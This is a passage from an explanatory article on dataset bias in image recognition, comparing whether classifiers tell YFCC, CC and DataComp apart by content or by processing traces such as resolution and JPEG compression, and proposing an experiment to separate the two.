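In one control, they used an AI program to enlarge DataComp pictures and tried to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. The content was the same, so a method that measures only content should score 50 percent. Clustering scored 50.01 percent, while the linear classifier scored 76.61 percent. DINOv2's features therefore contain traces of processing, which probably account for some of the 66.91 percent. The control also shows that clustering can miss a difference that a linear classifier easily finds in the same features.

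Clustering can miss differences in content in the same way. Suppose two datasets each have half animals and half vehicles, but 80 percent of the pictures in the first are outdoors and 80 percent of those in the second are indoors. If animals and vehicles differ more in the features than indoor and outdoor scenes do, two clusters will separate animals from vehicles and match the datasets only 50 percent of the time. A classifier that uses the setting will identify the correct dataset 80 percent of the time, using only content.

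More clusters would reveal the difference in this example. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten and found no clear improvement, which rules out some simple cases, but web pictures show far more than ten kinds of scene. Clustering worked well on their test datasets, such as CIFAR-10, because the pictures there differ mainly by class.

A short calculation clarifies what the clustering score can show. Let p_i(s) be the share of pictures in dataset i that have content s. With K datasets of equal size, the best possible accuracy from content alone is

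A = (1/K) Σ_s max over i of p_i(s).

Any rule that uses only content scores at most A. Matching clusters to datasets is such a rule if the clusters reflect only content, so its 46.95 percent accuracy is a lower bound on A. The caption classifier of Zeng and colleagues scored 66.1 percent. If captions carry almost no information about processing, content alone is enough to identify the dataset about two thirds of the time. A could be higher still, because captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

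The two sides agree more about the datasets' content. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the correctly clustered pictures from YFCC were mostly outdoor scenes, those from DataComp mostly products and graphics, and those from CC mostly people and indoor scenes. Their descriptions of YFCC and DataComp match those of Zeng and colleagues.

### Consequences for a classifier trained on one dataset

Even if a network can accurately identify which dataset an image came from, a classifier trained on one dataset won't necessarily fail on another. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are easy to tell apart, yet classifiers rank almost identically on both. Liu and He tested transfer more directly by training MoCo v3 on each of six datasets and measuring its loss on all six. On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A model trained on an equal mixture of the six, with the same total number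 of images, had the lowest average loss. These losses come from an artificial matching task, so they don't show how many recognition errors the models would make.

Differences in content between datasets affect a classifier in the way Torralba and Efros described. For example, a classifier trained on DataComp might recognise a mug less reliably on a crowded table than on a white background.

Differences in resolution matter mainly when image size correlates with class, for example because most pictures of one class came from a website that stores small files. A classifier can then use blur as evidence for that class, much as classifiers in the X-ray experiments used the hospital as evidence for pneumonia.

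Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found this pattern when they controlled the processing themselves in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They froze 47 pretrained networks and labelled each test picture from the training pictures with the most similar features. For some networks, accuracy changed markedly when JPEG compression depended on the class. If the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression level and the right class didn't, the nearest matches were often pictures of the wrong object. When compression varied at random across classes, accuracy was only slightly below normal. CLIP and similar models were the most sensitive, and networks trained without labels or captions, including DINOv2, were the least.

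### Separating content from processing

A decisive experiment would vary content and processing independently. None of the three studies of YFCC, CC and DataComp did this with real photographs, but the experiment would take only three steps.

1. Take large pictures from a single source and divide them at random into three groups. Give each group the sizes and compression levels of one of the datasets, then train a network to name the group. The content is the same on average, so any accuracy above 33 percent comes from processing.
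2. Choose pictures from the three datasets with the same original sizes and compression levels, and train a network to name the dataset. Accuracy above 33 percent now comes mainly from content.
3. Train a network on the ordinary datasets and test it on pictures from one dataset with the processing of another. Its answers show which cue it follows when the two conflict.

Research on detecting AI-generated pictures has already used parts of this design. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied a dataset of real photographs saved as JPEG files and generated pictures that were uncompressed. A detector trained on it recognised 80.5 percent of uncompressed real portraits as real. When the researchers heavily compressed the same portraits, the detector recognised 100 percent of them, although their content hadn't changed.

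Matching real and generated training pictures by compression, size and ImageNet class can improve a classifier as well as reveal what it had learned. In one experiment, matching removed more than three quarters of the training pictures, but a ResNet-50's average accuracy across eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent.

Saving every picture again in the same format isn't enough to match them. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a picture compressed twice differs from one compressed once, so the earlier compression can still show. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a test that gave real and generated pictures the same final resizing and compression. The paper also describes a second version with JPEG files, which was not run because it could have created a new shortcut.

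Matching the datasets by image size can also change their content. If DataComp's small pictures are mostly product thumbnails, leaving them out removes many of the products that distinguish it from YFCC. The second step would then understate how much the full datasets differ in content, so readers would need to consider its result alongside those of the other two steps.
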